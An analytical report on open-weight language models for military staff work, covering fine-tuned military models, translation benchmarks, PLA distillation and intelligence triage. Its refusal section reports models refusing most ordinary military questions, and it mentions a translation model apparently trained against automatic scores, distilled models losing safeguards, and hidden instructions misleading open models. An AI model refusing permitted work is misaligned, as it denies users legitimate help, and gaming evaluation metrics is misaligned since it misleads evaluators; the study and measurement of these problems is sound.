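The last two columns give scores out of 100 on the project's own test. Much of the gain came from the question-answer pairs. A version that skipped continued pretraining but went through the other two stages still scored 84.6 on multiple choice. The final run took about 166 processor-hours on Nvidia B200 chips, which would cost about $830 at an assumed rental price of $5 an hour. Any defense ministry could afford that, though the figure excludes staff, data creation and failed runs.

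Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", overlaps with these stages. A developer who has the teacher's weights can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the finished text, which then serves as ordinary fine-tuning data. Park and colleagues' question-answer pairs are distillation in this broad sense, with Qwen3-30B as the teacher. On the multiple-choice part of the military test, the student scored 86.0 and the teacher 78.1. This can happen because the teacher was given the source passage when it generated the training answers but not when it took the test.

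### The Army's first attempts

The Army center's own model, TRACLM, went through three generations. For the first, Ruiz and Sell trained a 3-billion-parameter model on raw text from Army publications, but it could not reliably follow instructions. They built the second on Meta's Llama 2 and added 52,000 general question-answer pairs. It answered questions but struggled with follow-ups. They built the third on a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, and used Mixtral, a larger open model, to turn more than 4,300 Army documents into about 500,000 question-answer pairs for its training.

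On 577 multiple-choice questions from real Army courses, the three generations scored 31.5, 57.7 and 69.9 percent. These gains didn't come from Army data alone, because the starting model also improved each time. Mistral's own instruction-following version of the third generation's starting model scored 60.8 percent, so a fairer estimate is that Army training added about nine points.

Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters and no Army training, scored 72.9 percent on the same questions. It answered 17 more correctly than TRACLM, a gap that could be chance. But Meta released Llama 3 only about seven months after the Mistral model, so waiting for the next public model would have raised scores at least as much as the whole adaptation project did. TRACLM beat the much larger Mixtral on three of five Army tasks, but these were exercises such as guessing a hidden word or judging whether one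 sentence follows another. On the real exam questions, Mixtral answered two more correctly.

TRACLM could process only about 3,000 words at a time, and Ruiz and Sell found that its output contained more fabrications as it approached that limit. They judged that it could not handle long transcripts. Current open models can process far longer texts, so they no longer have this weakness.

### EdgeRunner's claim of parity

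EdgeRunner AI made its model, EdgeRunner 20B, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models turned military documents into 1.6 million training records. One model summarized each document, another wrote questions and answers from its passages, and a third approved, corrected or discarded each pair.

The company compared its adapted model with GPT-5 on four test sets. A former Army cyber expert wrote the 142 cyber questions and answers without AI. The other three sets, written with AI help and checked by three Army officers, cover combat arms (mainly infantry), combat medicine and general military knowledge. Each model took every test at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. A grading model based on Meta's Llama 3.3 compared each answer with the reference answer.

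| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | −5%, tie (p = 0.752) | −27%, tie (p = 0.102) | −35%, **win** (p = 0.023) |
| Combat medic | 446 | −8%, tie (p = 0.574) | +32%, tie (p = 0.082) | +69%, **loss** (p = 0.002) |
| Cyber | 142 | +24%, tie (p = 0.512) | +39%, tie (p = 0.420) | −9%, tie (p = 0.805) |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | +5%, **loss** (p = 0.002) | −5%, **win** (p = 0.003) | −5%, **win** (p = 0.005) |

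The percentages, calculated from the company's published figures, show how many more or fewer errors EdgeRunner 20B made than GPT-5 at the same setting. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The company declared a winner when p was below 0.05 and a tie otherwise, which gives EdgeRunner 20B three wins, two losses and seven ties. The company summarized these results as matching or exceeding GPT-5 "with 95%+ statistical significance" in all but two cases.

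That summary misreads the ties. A p-value above 0.05 means the test failed to find a difference, which happens easily when the test has few questions. On the cyber set at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5, but the 95 percent confidence interval implied by the p-value runs from about 56 percent fewer errors to about 135 percent more. To show equality, the company would have had to state beforehand how large a difference it would tolerate, then ask enough questions for the whole interval to fit within that margin.

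These percentages are based on very few errors. FitzGerald and colleagues withhold the actual scores, but their margins of error limit how high the error rates can be. If a model gets a share *e* of *n* questions wrong, the standard error of *e* is at most √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*). GPT-5's standard error on the 142-question cyber set is 41 percent of its error rate, which is possible only if *e* is about 4 percent or less. GPT-5 therefore missed at most six questions, and the 39 percent difference comes to about two questions.

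Running twelve comparisons also makes it more likely that at least one result will appear significant by chance. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.004. One win and both losses remain significant at the lower threshold.

The 5,000 general questions are the company's best evidence. The two models' error rates were within about 5 percent of each other at every setting, and the sample is large enough to make that comparison precise. But the questions came from the same kind of pipeline that made the training data. The company used different prompts and removed test items whose wording closely matched a training record, but two differently worded questions can still draw on the same page of a manual. EdgeRunner 20B was also trained on more than a million answers of this type, while GPT-5 had to infer what the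 grader would accept. On the cyber questions, which had no such link to the training data, EdgeRunner 20B had no significant win.

Without the hidden scores, an officer also cannot tell from a tie with GPT-5 whether the model is good enough. By the same calculation as above, GPT-5's own error rate on the general questions could have been as high as 40 percent.

The company keeps the questions secret too, for national security reasons, although American service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. Secrecy keeps the questions out of other models' training data, but it also means that outsiders have to trust a vendor's report on its own product and cannot check for wrong reference answers or lenient grades. The few published samples are undemanding. One is about how artillery units return fire when the enemy is jamming them. A fluent general answer could pass, because the reference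 answer is a single sentence that lists prearranged fire missions, manual calculation, backup communications and passive sensors.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model. In more than 40 full runs, the company found that the size of each adjustment to the weights mattered a great deal. In two otherwise similar runs, adjustments ten times larger doubled the errors on the general military questions. A unit that wants its own version therefore needs a decent test before it gathers more data.

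### How much of the gap adaptation closes

EdgeRunner's comparison with GPT-5 leaves out the unadapted gpt-oss-20b, so it doesn't show what the military training added. Park and colleagues did test the unadapted model. Their benchmark has 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open ones, and another language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the open answers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open answers |
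|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 72.3 |
| Adapted 8B model | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieval | 80.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 55.2 |

Adaptation closed more than half of the gap between plain Qwen3-8B and GPT-5, gaining 8.7 of 14.9 points on multiple choice and 9.3 of 17.1 on open answers. The adapted model still got 14 percent of the multiple-choice questions wrong, against 8 percent for GPT-5. The adapted model was weakest on the steps and structure of doctrinal processes, which staff officers often have to look up, scoring 80.5 on multiple choice and 54.6 on open answers.

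Two features of the test bias the result in opposite directions. GPT-5 itself filtered the questions, rating each candidate for clarity and for whether the answer was correct, and the team kept about a third of the open questions and an eighth of the multiple-choice ones. Any sound question that GPT-5 rejected because it misunderstood the passage could no longer count against it, which probably raised its score. The questions and reference answers also came from the pipeline that had produced the training data, though from passages that the team held back. This favors the adapted model because it had learned what such answers look like. Nobody has measured either effect, so 59 percent is a rough figure.

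Humans checked only part of this. Five practitioners from a defense company reviewed 400 of the questions and accepted them all, though a question could fail one criterion and still pass. Two evaluators with defense experience also graded answers to 100 open questions, giving the adapted model 62.8 and the two Qwen models 59.5 and 55.4. They did not grade GPT-5, so no human has confirmed the gap between it and the adapted model, which matters most here. The machine grader comes from the same company as GPT-5. Hanwha Systems paid for 96 percent of the work.

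Letting Qwen3-8B retrieve three passages from the document collection, without this training, raised its score by 3.6 points on multiple choice and 5.2 on open answers, which is 41 and 56 percent of the gains from adaptation. Retrieval also increased the time per answer from 0.4 to 3.9 seconds. Park and colleagues had removed the passages behind the test questions from the collection to avoid giving the answers away. A headquarters would make sure that its collection included the right manual, so the experiment probably understates how much retrieval would help in an office.

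The training often supplies recent information, as one of the project's own examples shows. Asked why Secretary Hegseth objects to a culture of "blemish-free" records, plain Qwen3-8B replied that Lloyd Austin was the defense secretary and suggested that the name was a mistake. The adapted model, whose training data included the news, answered well. Plain Qwen3-8B failed because its information was out of date, not because of poor military reasoning. A clerk could supply the missing information by attaching the relevant speech.

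### The models missing from the comparison

Both studies compare small open models with GPT-5. GPT-5 was 13 months old and well behind the frontier when SALUTE appeared in September 2026, so an open model could beat it and still trail current closed models. A small model's loss to GPT-5 also wouldn't show that open models are inadequate, because a military with its own servers can run models with far more than 8 or 20 billion parameters.

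A headquarters needs to know how the best open model compares with the best closed one, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.2, on the same military questions with the same documents attached. Neither study makes this comparison. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matches closed models from about September 2026, a year after GPT-5, so it would probably do at least as well as GPT-5 on these tests without any military training. That is a guess from general benchmarks, which may not predict recall of Army regulations well.

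Outsiders can't easily run the comparison on existing tests. Park and colleagues looked for other defense benchmarks and found that the Army does not share MilBench, the test suite built for TRACLM, that JointStaffBench is open only to eligible government and allied personnel, and that WARBENCH, a test of tactical decisions, had no public download.

Small adapted models make more sense for units that cannot reach a server. FitzGerald and colleagues measured gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air, or about 17 words, which is faster than anyone reads. It reached 95 tokens a second on a more powerful MacBook Pro, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet. The company concedes that small models may be inferior "holistically" and claims parity only for specialized uses. A medic without a radio link would otherwise have a printed manual or nothing, so a modest gap to GPT-5 hardly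 matters.

### Questions the models refuse

Developers train models to refuse requests that look dangerous. Ordinary military questions often mention weapons, killing or terrorism, so a model may refuse them even when it could answer. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 such questions. US Army veterans, mainly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without AI help.

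| Model | Weights | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | Open | 48.4% | 48.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Open | 28.5% | 64.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 22.3% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | Adapted from gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 96.7% |
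| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | Closed | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Closed | 1.5% | 97.3% |

In the remaining cases the model changed the subject, returned a blank or said that it lacked the information. Willingness to answer varied more by developer than by type of model. OpenAI's models, both open and closed, refused almost everything, and newer or stronger models were no more willing. Access to the weights helps with this problem, but frontier training would not.

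EdgeRunner 20B, which supposedly equals GPT-5 on military tasks, refused 97 percent of these questions, as often as the model it was built from. Training on 1.6 million military records had added knowledge without reducing refusals.

These rates are a poor guide to how often models would refuse daily paperwork. The veterans chose questions that were realistic and common but also likely to trigger a refusal, so a clerk drafting a leave policy would see far fewer refusals. gpt-oss-20b refused 78.5 percent of 1,500 machine-written variants of the same questions, which shows how much the rate depends on the choice and wording of the questions. In routine work, the most immediate risk of refusal is in translation and summaries, where the source document may describe an attack. This test covered neither task.

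The scoring also counted a vague reply as an answer if it lacked a phrase such as "I can't". Software searched for such phrases first, and a grading model examined only the replies that contained one. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Three grading models agreed with one another at least 98.6 percent of the time, but FitzGerald and colleagues had not yet compared the models' judgments with human ones. The company sells military models, so it gains if buyers think general ones are unusable.

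### Distillation in Chinese military papers

PLA researchers have used distillation to transfer the abilities of American models to networks where they cannot use the models themselves. The Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. It drew on research by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who had analyzed over 60 of the papers and published *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) on July 30.

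In the case closest to office work, researchers at PLA Unit 96941 had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write short summaries of what pieces of code do, then trained a smaller Chinese model on those summaries. The smaller model could run entirely inside military networks, which mattered because the researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. Cheung quotes their finding that the two models' summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or concision.

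Reuters says the unit used GPT-3.5 on sensitive military code. If so, the unit sent an American company the kind of material it wanted to protect. Perhaps the training examples were harmless and only the finished model was meant to handle secrets, but the published accounts don't make this clear. They also disagree about the unit. Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, whose unit numbers begin with 96.

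"No significant differences" may only mean that the sample was small, as with EdgeRunner's ties. The paper is still a useful example of a modest standard. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and by the time the paper appeared in 2025 the unit could have downloaded stronger models for free. The unit's researchers were apparently content to match a three-year-old model, because describing a piece of code for a colleague did not require more.

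Other teams used teacher models well below the frontier. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, to write training examples for a program that sorts social media posts. (Cheung's footnote for this paper seems to belong to a different one, so the reference needs checking.) A team at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. The team reported that this greatly improved its own model. Several of the papers with the clearest combat uses, such as target recognition at sea, are about image models and are not relevant to staff work.

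Cheung sees distillation as important to Chinese AI but "not decisive". Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers describe work with models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung therefore treats them as showing the minimum the PLA can do now. The papers are weak evidence that the PLA uses these distilled models, because a researcher can publish one that no unit installs. Anthropic told Reuters that a distilled model may lose the safeguards of the original.

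Imitating a teacher's reasoning is harder than copying its answers. Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military researchers are trying to capture the reasoning steps of Western models, which are expensive to develop. EdgeRunner tried something similar with an open teacher, gpt-oss-120b, which wrote out reasoning for the training questions that EdgeRunner then added to the data. FitzGerald and colleagues report that the results got worse in every case, but in their own figures, errors rose at all three effort levels on the 5,000 general questions and fell at two of the three on the medical questions. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that plain question-answer pairs work better when the goal is to add knowledge.

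The teacher does not have to be a closed American model, since anyone can download the Army's Mixtral or the SALUTE team's Qwen3-30B.

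## Translation

Open-weight models translate written text in widely used languages about as well as closed models, and sometimes better than professional translators. They are less reliable in languages with little training text. With recorded speech, many of the errors occur in transcription, before the language model receives the text. The evidence is better than for most staff tasks because professional translators score the leading models every year in a public competition.

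### From a captured page to a report

Suppose a patrol photographs the pages of a captured notebook. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the images into text, a language model drafts an English translation, and a linguist corrects the draft against the original pages. An analyst then uses the translation in a report. An intercepted recording is processed the same way, except that speech recognition software produces the text. Mistakes in this first step carry over into the translation. If the OCR software reads a 3 in a map reference as an 8, even a perfect translation of the text will contain the wrong reference, and the linguist will notice only by looking at the photograph.

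Most captured material doesn't need this much attention. Gisting means finding out roughly what a text is about, to decide whether a linguist should work on it. A gist of the notebook only has to show that it lists fuel deliveries and is not a diary, while a translation that a commander will act on has to get every name, number, date and negation right. A gist can be useful despite clumsy grammar and some wrong words, but its mistakes are harder to discover because nobody rereads a document that the gist made look irrelevant.

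*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its newest open translation models, gives an example of a mistranslated name. Tencent's previous model translated the name Xia Yuyu in a headline as "summer rains", the literal meaning of the characters. An analyst who searched the translations for that name would have missed the item. The new model translated the name correctly.

In the same report, two AI judges checked 5,000 real-world texts translated by Hy-MT3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. They scored only 2.2 percent of the translations below 60 out of 100, but found at least one mistranslation in 31.8 percent and an omission or addition in 5.5 percent. Nearly all of the translations would be good enough for gisting, while about a third would need correction before anyone acted on them.

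### How raters score a translation

Word-matching scores such as BLEU can miss a reversed meaning, so the better evaluations use people. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, classify it and label it minor or major. A common version counts a minor error as one point and a major error as five. In the following example, the correct translation is "Do not move the trucks to the northern depot on Friday."

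| System | Translation | Errors | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Do not move trucks to the northern depot in Friday. | Missing article (1), wrong preposition (1) | 2 |
| B | Move the trucks to the northern depot in Friday. | Reversed negation (5), wrong preposition (1) | 6 |

Both systems made two errors, but B gets three times as many points. The weights still understate the difference for a military reader, because a longer message with six missing articles would also get six points, even though those errors would not send a driver to the wrong place.

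Average scores can also hide rare but serious errors. Reversing the meaning of one sentence in 500 adds only 0.01 penalty points per sentence to a system's average. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) lists Chinese–English averages from a 2020 competition of 3.43 points for the better human translation and 5.03 for the best machine. A system could therefore move well up such a ranking while reversing more sentences than before.

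Translation ratings also depend on who gives them. Researchers announced in 2018 that machines had matched people at translating Chinese news into English. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that professional translators could still tell human translations from machine ones, and that crowd workers' ratings agreed poorly with the professionals' MQM scores.

The competition now mostly uses a simpler method, Error Span Annotation, in which raters mark minor and major errors and then score each passage from 0 to 100. Even trained raters disagree a good deal. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that raters' scores correlated at 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.36 for Russian and 0.23 for Chinese. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a linguist would notice any difference.

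### What the raters found

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the competition, in which all systems translate the same recent texts. In 2025 the organizers tested 60 systems and had people score about 19 of them in each language pair. The table gives the scores for the 14 pairs that used the 0–100 scale. The last column shows the scores of a small translation model built on Tencent's Hunyuan. This model competed in a section that required teams to publish their models' weights.

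| Language pair | Professional translator | Best closed model | Best open-weight model added by the organizers | Shy-hunyuan-MT (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English→Chinese | 82.1 | 86.9 (Claude 4) | 85.0 (DeepSeek-V3) | 88.2 |
| English→Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 73.6 (DeepSeek-V3) | 80.2 |
| English→Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 86.2 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 88.4 |
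| Czech→Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 89.0 (DeepSeek-V3) | 91.8 |
| Czech→German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 88.1 (DeepSeek-V3) | 87.2 |
| English→Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 85.1 (DeepSeek-V3) | 87.1 |
| English→Italian | – | 79.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 73.2 (Command A) | 78.7 |
| English→Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 78.7 (DeepSeek-V3) | 92.2 |
| English→Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 79.3 (DeepSeek-V3) | 79.9 |
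| English→Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 74.0 (Command A) | 3.2 |
| English→Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 47.2 (EuroLLM 22B) | 70.3 |
| English→Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 57.4 (TowerPlus 9B) | 63.2 |
| English→Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 77.3 (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.7 |
| English→Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 6.0 (Aya Expanse 8B) | 4.8 |

An open model beat the best closed one in Chinese and came within about three points of it in eight other pairs. In seven of the 13 pairs with a human translation, at least one of the open models in the table outscored the professional translator. By that standard, open models were good enough for those seven pairs in 2025. But Kocmi and colleagues note that the competition's human translations don't get the revision that sworn or published translations do. A military translation that people will act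 on should be closer to the sworn kind.

The remaining two language pairs were scored in MQM points, where fewer is better. From English to Korean, human translators had 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for Shy-hunyuan-MT and 2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was wider from Japanese to Chinese, with 3.5 points for humans, 4.4 for Gemini and 6.1 for Shy-hunyuan-MT.

Some of Gemini's lead may come from the organizers letting it reason before answering, while they ran the open Qwen3-235B without reasoning. Reasoning brought Gemini's bill to about $251, compared with about $7 for DeepSeek-V3. In Tencent's tests, reasoning raised the average score of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 86.0 to 92.1. A headquarters that runs its own model can use quick answers without reasoning for gisting and slower answers with reasoning for important documents.

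The competition has a larger weakness for intelligence work, because none of its 16 language pairs in 2025 translates into English. An American analyst needs to translate from languages such as Russian or Arabic into English. Models are trained on far more English than any other language, so they should usually write better English than Estonian. The low scores in the table therefore probably exaggerate how badly the same models would translate an Estonian document into English, but these results don't show by how much.

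*North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, says that the best systems have mostly "solved" WMT24++, an older public test, and that the 2026 competition's test is much harder. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would score every system this time and that the organizers would focus on open-weight models when making their own selection. The comparison site LLM Reference lists the resulting average ranks across language pairs in *Best LLM for translation* (2026), where a lower rank is better.

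| Model | Weights | Average rank by human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 17.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 22.0 |
| Command A+ | Open | 26.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 32.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 39.8 |

The closed models were clearly ahead, but rankings don't show the size of the gap. In the 2025 English–Ukrainian results, first and eleventh place were only 4.5 points apart. The 2026 field had more than forty entries, many of them specialized translation systems, so a model could rank seventeenth and still produce a draft that a linguist would be happy to correct.

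### Languages with little training text

The open models in the 2025 table fell furthest behind in Estonian, Icelandic and Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. In Bhojpuri the cause was evidently training, since Algharb, a system another team built on a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, scored 91.1, almost as high as the human translator. No system did well in Maasai. Many wrote Swahili instead, and even the professional translation scored below 10. The raters' scores for Maasai correlated at only 0.17, so they may reflect differences between raters as much as the quality of the translations.

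Tencent's tests are newer and cover more languages. gpt-oss-120b assigned the scores below. Unlike Tencent's, the large general models in the table reasoned before translating.

| Model | Weights | English with 31 well-covered languages | English with 64 lower-resource languages | Mandarin with Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 93.2 | 90.8 | 70.2 |
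| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 91.8 | 88.1 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 92.5 | 89.4 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | 92.1 | 89.4 | 67.9 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | Open | 91.4 | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 91.7 | 85.8 | 55.3 |
| Hy-MT3-1.8B | Open | 86.6 | 74.1 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Open | 87.5 | 67.4 | 38.9 |

The strongest open and closed models score within a few points of each other, even in the lower-resource languages. Size and specialization matter more than whether a model is open. Gemma 4 E4B, small enough for a laptop, scores 20 points lower in the second column than in the first. The last column is the most relevant to an intelligence service, in this case China's. Tencent's specialized model matches Claude there, and its weights take up about 15 GB at four bits per parameter.

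These figures probably overstate the models' quality. Tencent chose the tests, and one of them, FLORES-200, has been public since 2022, so its sentences may be in the training data. AI judges also favor some systems. Tencent's main pair of judges, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, gave DeepSeek's model the highest average, while another judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored Claude higher. In 2025, automatic scoring put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one WMT language pair, but human raters then ranked it considerably lower and, in Icelandic, scored it 24 points below the human translator. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that its developers had used similar automatic scores as the reward in training.

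The direction of progress is easier to trust. Tencent's previous 30-billion-parameter model scored 67.8 with the main judges on translation between English and 64 lower-resource languages. Its new model, which is the same size, scores 92.7 because Tencent added those languages to its training. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) reports a similar result for African languages. A specialized model with 0.8 billion parameters beat Qwen3.5-122B on 14 of 15 automatic comparisons and tied on the last. A defense ministry with enough translated text could therefore often fix poor results in a rare language itself, without frontier-scale training.

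Where nobody has done that work, open models can trail closed ones by more, though this finding depends on the measure. *VoxSumm* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with two open models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-Omni, at summarizing English spoken news and translating the summaries. Gemini led the better open model by 0.11 in Amharic and 0.02 in Chinese on a score for similarity to a reference text. Its lead was about 0.09 in both languages on a score that predicts human ratings.

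Dialect causes a different kind of failure. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, many systems in the 2025 competition wrote the standard Arabic used in newspapers, which probably explains Shy-hunyuan-MT's score of 3.2. Gemini scored only 60.6, well behind the open Command A. These results are a reason for caution about using models to write leaflets or broadcasts in dialect. They are poor evidence about intercepts, because a model that can't write Egyptian Arabic may still understand it. Slang and careless spelling also remain a weakness. Kocmi and colleagues report that in specialized tests even the best systems still made errors on non-standard input and technical vocabulary.

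### Noisy speech and bad scans

Speech was the hardest material in the 2025 competition. The best system's score fell from 83.0 on news to 71.0 on speech in Estonian, from 86.1 to 71.9 in Italian, and from 83.6 to 77.0 in Russian, though in Egyptian Arabic it was higher on speech. The organizers took clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube and transcribed them with Whisper, an open speech recognition model. Whisper's transcripts sometimes included words that weren't spoken, and its Japanese transcripts had almost no punctuation. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to transcription errors, which affected both open and closed translation models unless a team worked from the audio.

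An intercepted radio call, with static and two people talking at once, would be harder to translate than a YouTube clip, and no WMT test resembles it. A military with a weak speech recognizer for some language would gain more from improving the recognizer than from buying a better translation model.

The closed model has a clearer advantage on scanned text. On VISTA-Bench, a test of text in everyday images, Tencent gave every model the same OCR output without the image. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.0, Hy-MT3-30B-A3B 45.7 and the open GLM-5.3 42.8. The models had to guess misread characters from context, which stronger models do better. The drawback for an intelligence service is that a repaired sentence reads smoothly, so a linguist has less reason to check it against the image.

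### Contractors and pilots

The contractor Lilt translates foreign intelligence on air-gapped government servers. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Lilt had used Llama, Gemma and its own models there. The gpt-oss models let such contractors run an OpenAI product offline for the first time in years. A WIRED article of November 2025, summarized in CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), described significant interest from the American military and its contractors in secure, offline systems they could customize.

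Later evidence suggests that gpt-oss does not translate well by current standards. In 2026, human raters placed gpt-oss-120b an average of ten ranks below Gemma 4 31B, which has about a quarter as many parameters. Lilt could not have made that comparison in 2025 because the Gemma model is newer. gpt-oss accepts only text, so a contractor needs separate software for recordings and scans. gpt-oss may be more useful for other parts of the job, such as sorting documents or answering questions about them once another model has translated them.

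Refusals could also be a problem, since gpt-oss-20b refused nearly all of the sensitive military questions that FitzGerald and colleagues asked it. The conference program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a new test set for models that refuse to translate. A linguist would notice a refusal immediately and could use another model, but in an automated gisting system, a captured bomb-making manual might go unread after a refusal. The software should therefore send every refusal to a person.

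No armed force seems to have published results from a translation pilot that include accuracy or hours saved. The PLA's August 2025 request, which included translation, is evidence only of demand. The case for using open models in military translation therefore rests on civilian tests.

### Where an open model is good enough

Those tests are strong enough evidence that open models can gist written text in Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian and other well-covered languages. Few translations are badly wrong, and the best open and closed models perform so similarly that switching between them would change few decisions about what to read.

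The case is nearly as clear for drafts that a linguist will correct. On Tencent's set of 5,000 real-world texts, its judges gave Hy-MT3-30B-A3B 91.3 points and GPT-6.1 Sol 92.5. Between Tencent's last two models, each extra point corresponded to about three fewer mistranslated texts per hundred. If the same ratio held here, GPT-6.1 Sol would spare the linguist about four corrections in a hundred documents. Assuming two minutes per correction, that would save eight minutes out of the days it takes to check a hundred documents against their originals. A headquarters with a large server could avoid even that small loss by running Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 93.5 on the same texts.

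Correcting a machine translation may also produce a better result than translating from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an AI judge to rank the 2026 entries. Machine translations corrected by people came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. But the judge may simply prefer text that stays close to the original's structure, as corrected drafts tend to do.

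A linguist needs to check translations from any of these models before anyone acts on them, whether or not frontier training continues. In 2025, even the best system for a language pair often scored below 90 on a passage, and switching from an open model to a closed one removes only some of the errors.

A unit needs to test any model locally before relying on it for rare languages, dialects or recordings, because public scores for these are sparse and often come from automatic metrics. If linguists check 1,500 sentences and find no reversed meanings, they can be about 95 percent confident that the model reverses the meaning of fewer than one sentence in 500. Finding none in 50 sentences would only rule out a rate above about one in 17.

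## Sorting open-source intelligence

Triage means sorting many incoming items so that analysts read the most important ones first. Open-weight models that run on a laptop are about as good as closed models at judging whether a news report is relevant. Closed models are somewhat better at assigning events to many detailed categories, but a small program trained on labeled examples can beat both. The main weakness of open models is that, in most published comparisons, hostile instructions hidden in a text mislead them more often than they mislead closed models. This evidence comes from civilian research. The best-known Chinese military model for open-source intelligence has published scores for answering questions, a different task from sorting.

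### From collection to the analyst

Suppose an intelligence desk follows fighting along a border, using software to collect and translate news articles, social media posts and official statements. The choice of sources limits the later analysis, because even a better language model can't find reports that weren't collected. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that GDELT, a large public database of news events, under-represents local-language reporting on conflicts in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

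The software then removes duplicates. Newspapers reprint agency stories, and databases such as GDELT add more duplicates by creating a separate row for each pair of actors and each type of event in a story. Comparing web addresses catches some copies, and comparing passages by meaning, as retrieval does, catches rewritten ones. The system should still record where each copy came from, so that twenty reprints of one agency story count as a single source but accounts from three reporters in different towns are counted separately.

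A language model filters the remaining items for relevance to the desk's question, then records who did what to whom, where and when for each relevant item. The software ranks these records, perhaps by how recent the event is, how close it is to friendly troops and how many independent sources reported it. The analyst gets the top-ranked records, each with a link to the original item.

### Precision and recall

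Recall is the share of important items that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are important. The false-alarm rate is the share of unimportant items that the system flags.

Suppose 10,000 items arrive in a day and 100 of them matter. A system with 90 percent recall flags 90 of the 100. If its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, it also flags 99 of the other 9,900. The analyst then has 189 items to read, of which 90 matter, so precision is 48 percent. In the table, only the false-alarm rate changes, and the analyst spends two minutes on each flagged item.

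| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Items to read | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 140 | 64% | 4.7 hours |
| 1% | 99 | 189 | 48% | 6.3 hours |
| 2% | 198 | 288 | 31% | 9.6 hours |
| 5% | 495 | 585 | 15% | 19.5 hours |

One analyst can finish the list in a working day at 1 percent but not at 2 percent. Overall accuracy does not show this difference. A program that flagged nothing would classify 99 percent of the items correctly.

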